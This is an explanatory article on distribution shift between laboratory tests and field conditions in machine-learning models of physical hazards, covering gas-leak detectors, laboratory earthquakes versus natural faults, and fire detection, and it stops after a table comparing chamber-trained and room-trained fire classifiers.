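# Distribution shift between laboratory tests and field conditions in machine-learning models of physical hazards

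## Controlled tests, field conditions and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It affects most applications of machine learning and is a particular problem for models of physical hazards. These models use sensor readings to detect or predict hazards such as fires, gas leaks, earthquakes, cracks in bridges and machine failures. Developers mostly train and evaluate them on controlled tests, in which experimenters produce the hazard deliberately and know its size, location and timing. The models are then used in field conditions, where hazards are not staged and their size and start time often remain unknown.

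In *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, a review of hazard models that use satellite data, Farajpoor and Narimani (2026) point out that the next event is not a random draw from an unchanged distribution. The next flood may occur in another river basin or under persistent cloud, or be observed by a sensor that was not used to develop the model. A test score estimates a model's performance under the test conditions, and how well it predicts performance under other conditions has to be tested.

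### Why the events are staged

Machine learning needs thousands of examples, and burning thousands of real houses to supply them is not possible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) faced this problem when it set out to predict flashover, the moment at which nearly everything flammable in a room ignites at once. According to NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger*, even hundreds of large-scale fire tests were not feasible, so the team simulated 5,041 fires in a three-bedroom house. *Data-Driven Fire Modeling* (2024) calls fire science "data starved" and also notes the use of simulated data.

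Structural engineers also have only a few well-known experimental benchmarks, including the Z24 bridge and a Hawk T1A aircraft. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) reports that the time and cost of damaging real structures have recently pushed the field towards simulated benchmarks. Earthquake data are limited by the length of the slip cycle, in which stress builds up and is released. *Predicting Fault Slip via Transfer Learning* (2021) notes that instruments on a natural fault generally record only part of one cycle, while a single laboratory experiment produces enough miniature earthquakes to train a model.

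*LangGas* (2025), which compares video datasets of gas leaks, warns that staging leaks with controlled releases carries a risk of fire and explosion, especially in partly enclosed spaces. Staged events also tend to look alike. In most videos of one of those datasets, gas leaves a chimney-like structure against the sky. Experimenters also tend to place leaks at the end of a pipe.

Field records are a limited substitute for staged tests because they are either scarce or collected for another purpose. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that an extensive search for real photographs of laboratory hazards yielded 13 hazardous scenes and 8 compliant ones. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem of purpose in records on automated cars. California's disengagement reports, which record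 when a test car drops out of automated mode, include mileage, but companies choose their own routes and vehicles, so the rates do not show whose system is safer. The crash reports that federal regulators collect count incidents without the exposure data needed to calculate rates. A gas company's repair log has a similar defect, since it lists only the leaks that somebody found.

The advantage of a controlled test is that the details of each event are known. The Methane Emissions Technology Evaluation Center (METEC) at Colorado State University releases gas from real oil and gas equipment, and companies use the resulting data to train their models as well as to test them. Under Zimmerle's (2020) *METEC Controlled Test Protocol* for continuous monitors, the centre records the place, timing, composition and metered rate of every release, with the uncertainty of the rate. The test is single-blind,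 meaning the centre knows these details but the maker of the system does not. Zimmerle cautions that results apply only to the system as tested, so if a company installs more or better sensors at the centre than it would at a customer's site, the results may not apply there.

### From sensor to alarm

In a hazard detector, a sensor turns something physical, such as heat, vibration or gas concentration, into readings. Software condenses the readings into features, such as the highest concentration in the past ten minutes or the strength of a vibration at a certain frequency. The model combines the features into a single score that rises with the evidence for a hazard, and the system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A high reading alone is therefore not a detection. Zimmerle counts a detection only after the system's analysis has attributed the gas to an emission inside the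 facility.

Field conditions can differ from test conditions at any stage, from the environment to the sensors and software. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists mountings that loosen and add vibration, cameras that blur, rain heavier than the designers expected, and a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. The threshold usually stays at the value set during testing, even when conditions change.

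Several measures describe how well the chain works. The probability of detection is the chance that a real event of a given size triggers an alarm. Zimmerle treats it as a curve or surface because it varies with the emission rate and the weather. The false positive rate is the share of non-events that trigger an alarm, and the positive predictive value is the share of alarms triggered by real events. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For models that predict a quantity, such as the time left before a fault slips, R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse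 than that.

Zimmerle's "false positive fraction" is the number of false alarms divided by the total number of alarms, which equals one minus the positive predictive value. A reader who mistakes it for the false positive rate may badly misjudge the device.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for the features and y for the truth of the matter, 1 if a hazard is present and 0 if not. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) in use differs from P(x, y) in training, and *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers after the fact, counts any change in it. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

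P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of a hazard given the features, which the model is trained to estimate. P(x | y) is the distribution of the features given that a hazard is present, or given that it is absent.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a model trained to detect wildfire smoke in daytime images is used at night. Smoke in a dark image should still be labeled as smoke, but the model wasn't trained on dark images.

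In prevalence shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Thorossian (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation*, gives the example of a swarm, a burst of many small earthquakes, which raises the event rate. Each event looks the same as before. By Bayes' theorem, P(y | x) also changes, so an ambiguous signal on the seismograph is more likely to be an earthquake during a swarm than in a quiet month.

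Concept shift changes both conditional distributions, P(x | y) and P(y | x), so the same input no longer indicates the same outcome. Thorossian's example is volcanic tremor, a sustained shaking whose mechanism changes during unrest, so a waveform once typical of one process later accompanies another.

Definitions of concept shift vary. Hodge and colleagues use the term only when P(x) stays constant, while *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) allows P(x) to change too. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) bases the definition on the direction of cause. When the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, concept shift is a change in P(x | y) while P(y) stays constant. The example below uses this definition because in most hazard detection the hazard causes the features, as when a leak raises a sensor reading.

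### An invented leak detector

A hypothetical gas detector has one feature, its gas reading, and sounds an alarm when the reading exceeds 2 units. In the controlled test, readings without a leak follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a leak adds 4 units. The threshold is two standard deviations above the average clean reading, so 2.3% of clean readings cause false alarms. It is also two standard deviations below the average leak reading, so the detector catches 97.7% of leaks.

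The device then goes to a working site, where other equipment vents gas on and off all day. This gives the background a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Wind also dilutes the plume, so a leak adds only 2 units. The threshold is now 0.25 standard deviations above the average clean reading and 0.75 standard deviations below the average leak reading of 3.5. Detection falls to about 77% and false positives rise to about 40%, although the device has not changed.

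| Invented setting | Background mean and s.d. | Leak adds | Threshold | Leaks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled test | 0 and 1 | 4 | 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| New background only | 1.5 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 96.0% | 40.1% |
| Dilution only | 0 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| Field (both) | 1.5 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 77.3% | 40.1% |
| Field, higher threshold | 1.5 and 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 15.9% | 2.3% |

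Dilution alone would have halved detection. The field detection rate is higher, at 77%, only because the raised and more variable background pushes weak leaks above the threshold, along with many readings that contain no leak. The operator cannot fix this by adjusting the threshold. Raising it to 5.5 units brings false positives back to 2.3%, but the detector then misses five out of six leaks. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, drops from 0.998 to 0.76.

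This is concept shift. Suppose leaks have the same prevalence in the test and in the field, accounting for one reading in ten. A reading of 3 units then means an 86% chance of a leak in the test but about a 12% chance in the field, so both P(x | y) and P(y | x) have changed.

How the shift is classified depends on what the model receives as x. If the detector also measured the wind and the current background, and had learned from tests across a wide range of both, it would encounter a new mix of familiar conditions at the same site, which is much closer to covariate shift. For the same reason, Thorossian's example of covariate shift, a new noise regime at a seismic station, fits the definition only as long as the new noise does not resemble an event.

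### What unlabelled field data can reveal

A site operator has many readings but hardly any labels, because no one has checked which readings came from leaks. Unlabeled readings can only be used to estimate P(x), the distribution of the readings.

They can therefore reveal covariate shift, but not whether it harms accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured a tabular model's accuracy on familiar and shifted inputs, using general benchmarks rather than hazard data. Accuracy fell from 90% to 7% on a forest-cover dataset divided by elevation, but rose from 82% to 91% on an income dataset. An alarm that responds to any change in the inputs would go off in both cases.

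Prevalence shift is also within reach, on one condition. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that one can estimate the new P(y) from unlabelled data if P(x | y) has not changed. For a detector that either alarms or stays quiet, the reasoning takes one line:

share of readings that alarm = prevalence × probability of detection + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

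The test supplies the last two quantities and the operator counts the alarms, so prevalence is the only unknown. At the invented site, about 44% of readings trigger an alarm. With the test's figures of 97.7% and 2.3%, the formula implies that 44% of readings come from leaks, when the true share is 10%. The formula is sound, but the condition does not hold at this site, and the operator cannot tell that from the alarm count.

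Concept shift can be invisible to monitors that read only the inputs x. If P(x) stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic computed from x alone. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) demonstrates this on 1.37 million consumer loans. The experiment flipped the recorded outcome (default or no default) of up to a quarter of the loans in a year and left the features unchanged. The readings of four label-free monitors did not change at all in any year. The paper acknowledges that this result was certain in advance, because the monitors never read the outcomes. The experiment is therefore more a check on the set-up than a discovery, but it does give a concrete example of the problem.

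At the invented leak site, the operator can tell that P(x) has changed but not whether P(y | x) has changed too. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and of P(x) in use, nobody can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier without assumptions strong enough to pin down P(y | x). In their example, inputs come from two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, whose proportions differ in the new setting. The same unlabelled data could arise because one class has become more common, or because the mix of inputs has changed while P(y | x) has stayed the same. The classifier's error rate differs between these two cases, so a method that estimates it correctly in one gets it wrong in the other. Even a few labels can help distinguish them. A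 crew sent out at random times with a handheld instrument learns things about P(y | x) that a year of raw readings does not contain.

In hazard work, the shift has a fairly short list of physical causes. Tests and field conditions can differ in scale (a rock sample in a press versus a natural fault), the building in which a fire burns, the background activity of a working site, the region, the season and its weather, and the equipment. Data leakage can hide the effect of equipment when recordings of one machine appear in both the training and test data. Events are also rarer in the field, since tests produce within weeks what a real site may see once in years. Published studies test for some of these causes far more often than for others. Of the 137 hazard applications that Farajpoor and Narimani audited, 31 held out whole events in their main evaluation, 25 held out regions, and two held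 out a sensor.

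## Change of scale, from laboratory earthquakes to natural faults

Laboratory earthquakes occur on faults that are often about ten centimetres across, while natural faults can run for hundreds of kilometres. Laboratory faults slip every few seconds, so a model can learn from complete slip cycles, which records of natural faults usually lack.

### The shear experiment

A common apparatus has three blocks side by side, with a thin layer of granular material, called gouge, in each of the two gaps. The gouge stands in for the crushed rock inside a natural fault. *The temporal limits of predicting fault failure* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with contact faces of 10 by 10 centimetres and gouge made of glass beads a little over a tenth of a millimetre wide. A fixed load presses the blocks together while a piston drives the middle one forward at 5 micrometres per second.

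At first friction holds the gouge almost in place, so the shear stress, the force per unit area along the fault, builds up. Eventually the gouge gives way, the middle block jumps and the stress drops sharply. This jump is a laboratory earthquake, or labquake. The layers then strengthen again and the stress builds until the next jump, a pattern known as stick-slip. Throughout the cycle the grains rub and shift, and a sensor on the apparatus records the small vibrations they produce, called acoustic emissions.

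*Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes* (Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and colleagues, 2017) was the first study to apply machine learning to this continuous recording to predict when the fault would fail. The researchers divided the recording into short time windows and calculated about 100 statistics for each, such as the variance, which measures how widely the signal fluctuates. They used the stress record to find when each labquake occurred and labeled each window with the time left until the next one. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the time left from the statistics. Each estimate used only a single window.

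The predictions had an R² of 0.89 on labquakes held back from training. A model that used only the regular spacing of the labquakes reached 0.3, so the acoustic signal improved the predictions a great deal. The random forest also stayed accurate when it was trained at one load and tested at others, where labquakes came at different intervals.

Variance was the most useful statistic early in the cycle. Near failure, statistics that respond to rare, large bursts also became useful. Rouet-Leduc and colleagues interpret these statistics as a fingerprint of the current friction and stress in the gouge. On that reading, the model estimates the fault's current state, which indicates the time to failure because the piston moves steadily and the gouge fails at a similar stress each time. For this to work on a natural fault, sensors would have to pick up a signal that depends on the fault's state,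 and that state would have to indicate the time to failure.

Predicting a fault's future behavior is harder, even in the laboratory. Wang, Johnson and colleagues trained a network to predict friction over the coming seconds, using an experiment with labquakes about ten seconds apart, and tested it on another experiment at a slightly higher load. Predictions more than about 2.5 seconds ahead were noticeably worse. The network also predicted some slips poorly and underestimated how far friction fell. *A dynamic informed deep-learning method for future estimation of laboratory stick–slip* (Yue, Qin and colleagues, 2025) forecasts 3 and 10 seconds ahead, but its input is measured shear stress, which seismologists can only infer on a natural fault.

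### Why the laboratory is the easier case

The laboratory's biggest advantage is repetition. According to *Using a physics-informed neural network and fault zone acoustic monitoring*, the data that train laboratory models are equivalent to centuries of fault motion. Paul Johnson, a geophysicist on several of these studies, said in a Los Alamos National Laboratory statement (2021) that major natural faults may slip only once in 50 to 100 years or longer.

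Labquakes are also fairly regular. Rouet-Leduc and colleagues recount how seismologists relied on regularity at Parkfield, California, on the San Andreas Fault. Similar earthquakes struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 21.9 years apart. Seismologists expected the next between 1988 and 1993, but it came in 2004. Irregular timing does not rule out prediction, though. *Machine Learning Can Predict the Timing and Size of Analog Earthquakes* describes a laboratory model of a subduction zone, where one tectonic plate slides under another. The standard deviation of the model's recurrence intervals was half their average, similar to the ratio in real subduction zones, and machine learning still predicted both timing and size well. It relied on reconstructing the loading history across the whole model, but few natural faults have a comparable record.

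The 2017 team also listed differences between its experiment and natural faults. The laboratory block moves at about 5 micrometres per second, or about 158 metres per year, thousands of times faster than natural faults, which move centimetres per year. Laboratory temperatures are very different from those at depth, although the pressures could match those on faults where fluids are under high pressure. The team also pointed to a similarity in the Gutenberg–Richter relation, which describes how the number of earthquakes falls as their size increases. The relation is much the same for the small slips before labquakes as for natural earthquakes, which suggests that the experiment captures some of the essential physics of friction.

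Slower loading may remove the acoustic signal altogether. According to *Acoustic Energy Release During the Laboratory Seismic Cycle*, the energy of the emissions depends on how fast the fault slips and on the contacts between grains. Slow enough slip should produce little or no acoustic energy, which should make predictions worse. This hypothesis needs more testing. If it is right, slow loading causes concept shift, because a quiet fault in the laboratory has usually slipped recently, while a very slow natural fault could be quiet at any stage of the cycle.

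Natural faults also differ in roughness, rock type and fluid content, and seismologists know little about these properties. Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2026) add in *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization* that monitoring networks have limited resolution. Their catalogue for the area within 50 kilometres of the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Türkiye contains 5,686 earthquakes recorded over about six years. Scuderi, Poggiali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Readapting PhaseNet to Laboratory Earthquakes* that a laboratory can record thousands of acoustic emissions within minutes.

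### Moving a model between laboratory settings

The usual remedy for a change of setting is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small amount of data from the new setting. In *Predicting Fault Slip via Transfer Learning*, a Los Alamos team measured how much this helps. The team trained a neural network on a computer simulation of a shear experiment, then applied it to recordings from a real one. The simulation was two-dimensional, and its plates were about 70,000 times less stiff than the real experiment's steel blocks. The team used the kinetic energy of the simulated grains in place of acoustic emissions, and the network predicted the coefficient of friction at each moment.

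| Training data | Average error on the real experiment |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | 4.232% |
| Simulation, then fine-tuning on 60 seconds of the real experiment | 1.650% |
| The same 60 seconds of the real experiment only | 1.137% |

The 60 seconds contained about six stick-slip cycles. In fine-tuning, the team retrained only the compressed middle part of the network, about a fifth of its parameters.

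These errors look small partly because friction varies little. In the same experiment, Wang, Johnson and colleagues report an average friction coefficient of 0.652 with a standard deviation of 0.041, so a model that always predicted 0.652 would be off by roughly 5%. By this measure, the network trained only on simulation did little better than a constant guess, although the team was impressed by how well it matched the timing of slips. Fine-tuning helped a lot, but with six real cycles available, training on those cycles alone worked better.

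Simulation could matter more when less than one full cycle is available, as on most natural faults. To imitate this, the team fine-tuned the network on a fragment of a single cycle, taken either just after a slip or just before one, and tested it on a second experiment at higher loads. The network followed the general trend in friction well but again got the size of the drops wrong. The fragment from after a slip worked slightly better, perhaps because it covered more frictional states. A comparison with a network trained only on the same fragment would show how much the simulation contributed.

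In the tests on the second experiment, the team scaled the network's output using the mean and standard deviation of the friction at each new load. Nobody would know these values in advance on a natural fault, which is another obstacle to using this method in the field.

Other laboratory studies have moved models between settings. In *Generalizable deep learning models for predicting laboratory earthquakes*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) kept most of what a network had learned on one fault configuration and retrained its regression head, the part that produces the final number. The network predicted time to failure and shear stress on a different configuration at several slip rates. *Deep Learning Can Predict Laboratory Quakes From Active Source Seismic Data* (2021) also found that models transferred to new laboratory datasets with much less training.

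Scuderi and colleagues adapted PhaseNet, a network that detects the waves of natural earthquakes, to detect acoustic emissions in the laboratory. They labelled by hand about 30,000 waveforms from experiments with either quartz gouge or glass beads. The detector still worked well when experimental conditions such as load changed, but a detector trained on one material did not work well on the other because their emissions have different frequencies. Fine-tuning quickly restored much of the lost performance. After fine-tuning, the detector trained on laboratory emissions also did better than a version of PhaseNet trained on natural earthquakes and fine-tuned in the same way.

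In all these cases, fine-tuning depends on labelled data from the new setting. Six cycles take a minute in the laboratory but would take 300 to 600 years on a fault that slips once every 50 to 100 years.

### Rougher and larger laboratory faults

Some researchers have instead made the laboratory fault more like a natural one. Karimpouli, Caus and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable machine learning for labquake prediction using catalog-driven features*, used three experiments on granite with rough, naturally fractured surfaces. They calculated 47 features from a catalogue of acoustic emissions, including how often emissions occurred and how tightly they clustered. Their networks predicted time to failure with an R² of 0.70, compared with 0.89 in the 2017 experiment. The two studies also used different features and models, so roughness may explain only part of the gap.

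Norisugi, Kaneko and Rouet-Leduc, in *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes in a Meter-scale Rock-friction Experiment*, worked with a much longer rock fault. They used only the location, time and magnitude of each small event, which earthquake catalogues also record for natural faults. They trained a model to predict the time to the next labquake from summary statistics for groups of consecutive events. Its predictions were accurate from tens of seconds to milliseconds before failure. The same approach had already worked on a simulated fault, from decades to minutes before the main earthquake.

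The team later compared the experiment with physics-based simulations to find out why the method worked. According to Kyoto University's *Can AI help us predict earthquakes?*, the key factor was the change in shear stress on the slowly creeping parts of the fault, which was more informative than the average stress across the whole fault. A ten-centimetre fault has much less room for stress to differ from one part to another. Because the model was trained on data from the metre-scale apparatus itself, the result shows that the method works at that size, but not that a model trained on a smaller fault would work at that size.

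Passelegue, Paglialunga and colleagues (2026), in *How predictable are laboratory earthquakes?*, assembled more than 1,000 laboratory earthquakes on a plastic fault measuring 400 by 100 millimetres. They fitted the fault with 38 strain gauges, 20 accelerometers and 14 acoustic sensors, and varied the pressure on it from 50 to 250 bar. Their graph neural networks, which handle data from many connected points, are meant to predict where and when these earthquakes will occur. They test the networks on whole experiments left out of training, which is stricter than testing on a later part of the same experiment, but every experiment uses the same apparatus and the same uniform fault.

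### Natural faults that slip often

To test the approach outside the laboratory, researchers need natural faults that slip often enough to provide training data. One is the Cascadia subduction zone beneath Vancouver Island, Canada, part of which moves in slow slip events that last for weeks and recur about every 13 or 14 months. Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and Johnson (2018), in *Breaking Cascadia's Silence*, used seismic recordings to estimate how fast the ground was moving. Hulbert, Rouet-Leduc and Johnson (2019), in *A Silent Build-up in Seismic Energy Precedes Slow Slip Failure*, then tried to predict the time left until the next slow slip.

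*Learning the low frequency earthquake daily intensity* estimated the daily activity of low-frequency earthquakes on the San Andreas Fault, which are weak, deep events associated with slow slip. During the 2018 eruption of Kīlauea, in Hawaii, the volcano's summit collapsed in dozens of steps, mostly one to two days apart towards the end, each with an earthquake of about magnitude 5. *Automatic speech recognition predicts contemporaneous earthquake fault displacement* (Johnson, Wang and Johnson, 2025) used seismic recordings to estimate ground movement there, and *Deep Learning Forecasts Caldera Collapse Events at Kīlauea Volcano* (McBrearty and Segall, 2024) predicted the time of the next collapse.

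| Study | Prediction | Type | Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rouet-Leduc and colleagues, Cascadia | Speed of ground movement | Present state | 2005–2008 | 2009–2017 | Correlation 0.66 |
| *Learning the low frequency earthquake daily intensity*, San Andreas | Daily activity of low-frequency earthquakes | Present state | Records of the same fault | Four separate years | Correlation 0.68 |
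| Johnson and colleagues, Kīlauea | Ground displacement now | Present state | About 16 days | About 16 days | R² 0.63; 17 of 20 slips timed correctly |
| Johnson and colleagues, Kīlauea | Ground displacement in the next 30 seconds | Forecast | About 16 days | About 16 days | R² 0.62; 3 of 20 slips timed correctly |
| Hulbert and colleagues, Cascadia | Time to next slow slip | Forecast | First half of 2005–2018 | Second half | Most events anticipated; 2018 event missed |
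| McBrearty and Segall, Kīlauea | Time to next collapse | Forecast | 29 cycles | Next 10 cycles | Error of 3.9 hours, using the first half-day of each cycle |

None of these teams ran a laboratory-trained model on a natural fault. They reused the laboratory method but trained each model on records from the site where they tested it. Los Alamos National Laboratory said in December 2021 that nobody had yet used its simulation-based transfer method on observations of the Earth. In January 2025, Johnson and colleagues still described training on simulations of full-sized faults as work in progress.

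The argument that laboratory results carry over to natural faults rests mainly on the fact that, in both the laboratory and Cascadia, the most useful statistics measured the energy of the seismic signal, which rose as failure approached. But the rise starts relatively later in Cascadia's cycle. *An exponential build-up in seismic energy suggests a months-long nucleation* reports that the energy begins to grow 5 to 7 seconds before failure in a laboratory cycle of about 10 seconds, and about 100 days before failure in a Cascadia cycle of about 14 months. A model that stretched the laboratory pattern to 14 months would predict growth starting seven to ten months before failure, so it would need at least some retraining on Cascadia's cycles.

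The estimates of present state are useful but rough. A correlation of 0.66 means the model accounts for about 44% of the variation in ground speed, averaged over 60 days. With only one hour of seismic data, the correlation falls to about 0.4.

The Kīlauea forecasts show that a good overall score can hide a failure to predict slips. Johnson and colleagues obtained almost the same R² for displacement 30 seconds ahead as for current displacement. The ground moves slowly for most of a cycle, so a model that only estimates its present position can score well on the 30-second forecast. When a slip occurred, the forecast usually showed the drop one step late, after the slip had entered the input. The team concluded that near-future prediction remains unresolved.

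The test period for the Cascadia forecast included only about six slow slips, too few for a reliable success rate. Hulbert and colleagues showed that a seasonal curve could not reproduce the predictions, which ruled out one simple explanation. They also found that a model trained only on catalogued tremor failed, so the useful information lay in weaker signals that the catalogue omits.

McBrearty and Segall had the clearest success with a forecast. A baseline that used only the lengths of earlier cycles was off by 14.1 hours. Their test was demanding because the cycles lengthened towards the end of the eruption. Eight of the ten test cycles lasted more than 1.45 days, compared with only one of the 29 training cycles. When they mixed early and late cycles at random between training and testing, the error fell by about 40%, so a random split would have considerably overstated how well the model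 predicted later cycles. The lengthening also made the baseline easy to beat, since an average of earlier cycles lags behind a trend.

Their model worked best with data from GPS and a tiltmeter, which measures changes in the slope of the ground, rather than the kind of signal used in the laboratory. With only a running count of earthquakes, the error was 13.6 hours, hardly better than the baseline. Adding that count to the GPS and tilt data raised the error from 3.9 to 5.2 hours, and McBrearty and Segall suspect that the pattern of seismicity shifted late in the eruption. They believe that the model tracks the stress on the fault as magma drains away, rather than detecting precursors, and that the collapse comes when the stress reaches a threshold. To check this, they gave the model artificial GPS records with a known stress history, and it predicted failure at a nearly constant level of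 stress.

At Kīlauea, a steadily draining magma reservoir loads the fault roughly as the piston does in the laboratory. McBrearty and Segall warn that direct training of this kind will be difficult on ordinary tectonic faults, which rarely have ground-movement records covering several cycles. In Cascadia, the deep, slowly slipping part of the fault has gone through many cycles since monitoring began, but the locked part above it, where the largest earthquakes start, last ruptured around 1700.

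### Large earthquakes

Karimpouli and colleagues applied a laboratory method to faults that produce large earthquakes. They used earthquake catalogues to calculate features, many of them developed for labquakes, for families of earthquakes clustered in space and time. An algorithm then sorted the families into categories without using the time of the large earthquake. The team built a separate set of categories for each region from that region's catalogue, so they too transferred a method rather than a trained model. The method estimates whether a fault looks critical, but does not predict the date or magnitude of an earthquake.

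The study covered the periods before five earthquakes. A distinctive category of tightly clustered events appeared over about eight months before the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake (magnitude 7.8). Similar changes appeared up to three months before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake in Italy (6.1) and about two weeks before the 2014 Iquique earthquake in Chile (8.1). No such category appeared before the 2016 Amatrice earthquake in Italy (6.2) or the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan (7.5).

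Three successes out of five are not a detection rate, since the team chose the first three earthquakes because earlier studies had already found unusual seismicity before them, and chose the other two as difficult cases. In a more realistic check, the team fitted the categories to an early part of each catalogue, then moved forward in time and looked for families that did not fit. New categories emerged before the same three earthquakes, but an expert would still have to judge how critical a new category was.

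The method's false-alarm rate is also hard to judge from the study, because every catalogue in it ends with a large earthquake. Some results hint that false alarms would occur. Small families from the most critical category appeared near Kahramanmaraş in 2018 and in central Italy in 2006–2007, years before the large earthquakes. At Noto, the most critical category consisted of aftershocks of a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2023, and the seismicity had returned to a less critical category before the magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck.

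## Change of room and building in fire detection and flashover prediction

Fire researchers, unlike seismologists, can stage the real hazard at full size, for example by burning a mattress in an actual bedroom. They cannot test every room, so they need to know how well results from one room or building carry over to another. This problem affects two kinds of model. Fire detection models use gas or smoke measurements to detect whether something is burning, while flashover models warn firefighters at a known fire that a room is about to ignite.

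### Standard test fires and nuisance tests

European manufacturers test fire detectors under EN 54, a family of standards that fixes the size of the test room, the fires, the positions of the detectors and the point at which a test ends. Solórzano, Eichmann and colleagues (2021), in *Early fire detection based on gas sensor arrays*, used such a room, measuring 10 by 6 by 4 metres, at the German company Minimax. In the smouldering wood fire, TF2, four dried beech sticks lie on a hotplate that reaches 600 °C in ten minutes. In TF3, 30 cotton wicks glow on a ring a metre above the floor. Each test ends when the smoke dims a beam of light by 2 decibels per metre, a loss of about 37% over one metre, or when the smoke detectors in the room go off.

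In a nuisance test, experimenters release something harmless that a detector might mistake for a fire. Solórzano and colleagues found that the standards had no suitable set of these tests for detectors that rely on gas sensors, so they made their own. They left petrol, ethanol, turpentine or vinegar to evaporate for 15 minutes, sprayed air freshener and cleaned the windows. They also overheated PVC pipe, PET plastic, cables and a circuit board to produce fires that the standard lacks. In the United States, the smoke alarm standards UL 217 and UL 268 now include a cooking test, partly because people disable alarms that go off too often.

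Fixed fires in a fixed room make it possible to compare two detectors fairly. They also remove most of what differs between buildings.

### How a room changes the signal

Suppose an invented smouldering fire gives off G = 1 litre of carbon monoxide a minute in a room of volume V, while ventilation replaces a volume Q of air every minute. If the gas mixes evenly, its concentration after t minutes is

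C(t) = (G/Q) · (1 − e^(−Qt/V))

In a sealed room this reduces to Gt/V. The international standard for carbon monoxide fire detectors, ISO 7240-6, sets the alarm level between 25 and 60 parts per million. This fire takes six minutes to reach 25 parts per million in the sealed 240 m³ test room and 45 seconds in a sealed 30 m³ bedroom. If ventilation changes the air in the test room twelve times an hour, the concentration levels off at about 21 parts per million, so a detector set to 25 never sounds.

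The ratio between two gases is steadier because, in this simple model, dilution lowers both by the same factor. The ratio depends mainly on the fuel. Smouldering wood and cotton give off a lot of carbon monoxide. Overheated PVC gives off little carbon monoxide but plenty of volatile organic compounds (VOCs), vapours that also come from solvents and cleaning products. A PVC fire can therefore produce gas sensor readings much like those from a spilled bottle of turpentine.

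Smoke and gases do not mix evenly in real rooms, especially early in a fire, when a narrow plume rises and spreads along the ceiling. Solórzano and colleagues compared two beech fires in the same room and found that some sensor signals differed by a factor of five, probably because the plume hit the sensors more directly in one of the fires. The effect of distance also depends on what a sensor measures. Larger smoke particles tend to settle before they reach a distant sensor, while carbon monoxide and the finest particles cross a room with less loss. Ultraviolet light reaches every sensor with a clear view of the flames, but a smouldering fire gives off hardly any.

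### The same room four months later

Solórzano and colleagues built a ceiling unit with sensors for carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide and nine others that respond to a broad range of gases. They ran three campaigns in the standard room, in November 2016, February 2017 and June 2017. The measurements spanned 15 months, including an earlier campaign in a small chamber. They trained two classifiers on the 45 tests of the first two room campaigns and tested them on the 25 tests of the third.

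The linear classifier performed better, detecting 11 of 13 fires (85%) and giving no false alarms for the 12 nuisances. It missed both PVC fires, although its training data included three PVC fires. The nonlinear classifier responded faster but detected only ten fires and classified a window cleaning as a fire. Part of the difference arose because the linear classifier had to indicate a fire for 60 seconds before the alarm sounded, and the nonlinear one for only 15.

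With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 98% for the 85% and about 74% to 100% for the 100%. The 12 nuisance tests also total only about three hours without a fire.

The main change between training and testing was time. The room and the unit stayed the same, most of the fires and nuisances were repeats, and the temperature varied by less than 5 °C between tests. The 85% therefore measures how well the detector performs over time in one room and gives little idea of how it would perform in another.

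### From a small chamber to a full-size room

A wood fire in the standard room takes about 45 minutes, plus the time needed to clear the air. To get more training data at lower cost, Solórzano and colleagues repeated many of their tests in a 272-litre chamber, about 1/880 of the room's volume, with a fume hood drawing air through it. They chose the amounts of material so that the sensor signals were about as strong as in the room. For ethanol, they used 100 millilitres in the room and 1.2 in the chamber, where scaling by volume alone would have given about a tenth of that.

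They then trained three versions of the linear model and tested each on the February campaign in the standard room.

| Training data | Fires detected | Nuisances ignored | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 tests in the standard room | 82% | 32% | 0.60 |
| 34 tests in the small chamber | 60% | 88% | 0.70 |
| Both | 90% | 81% | 0.89 |

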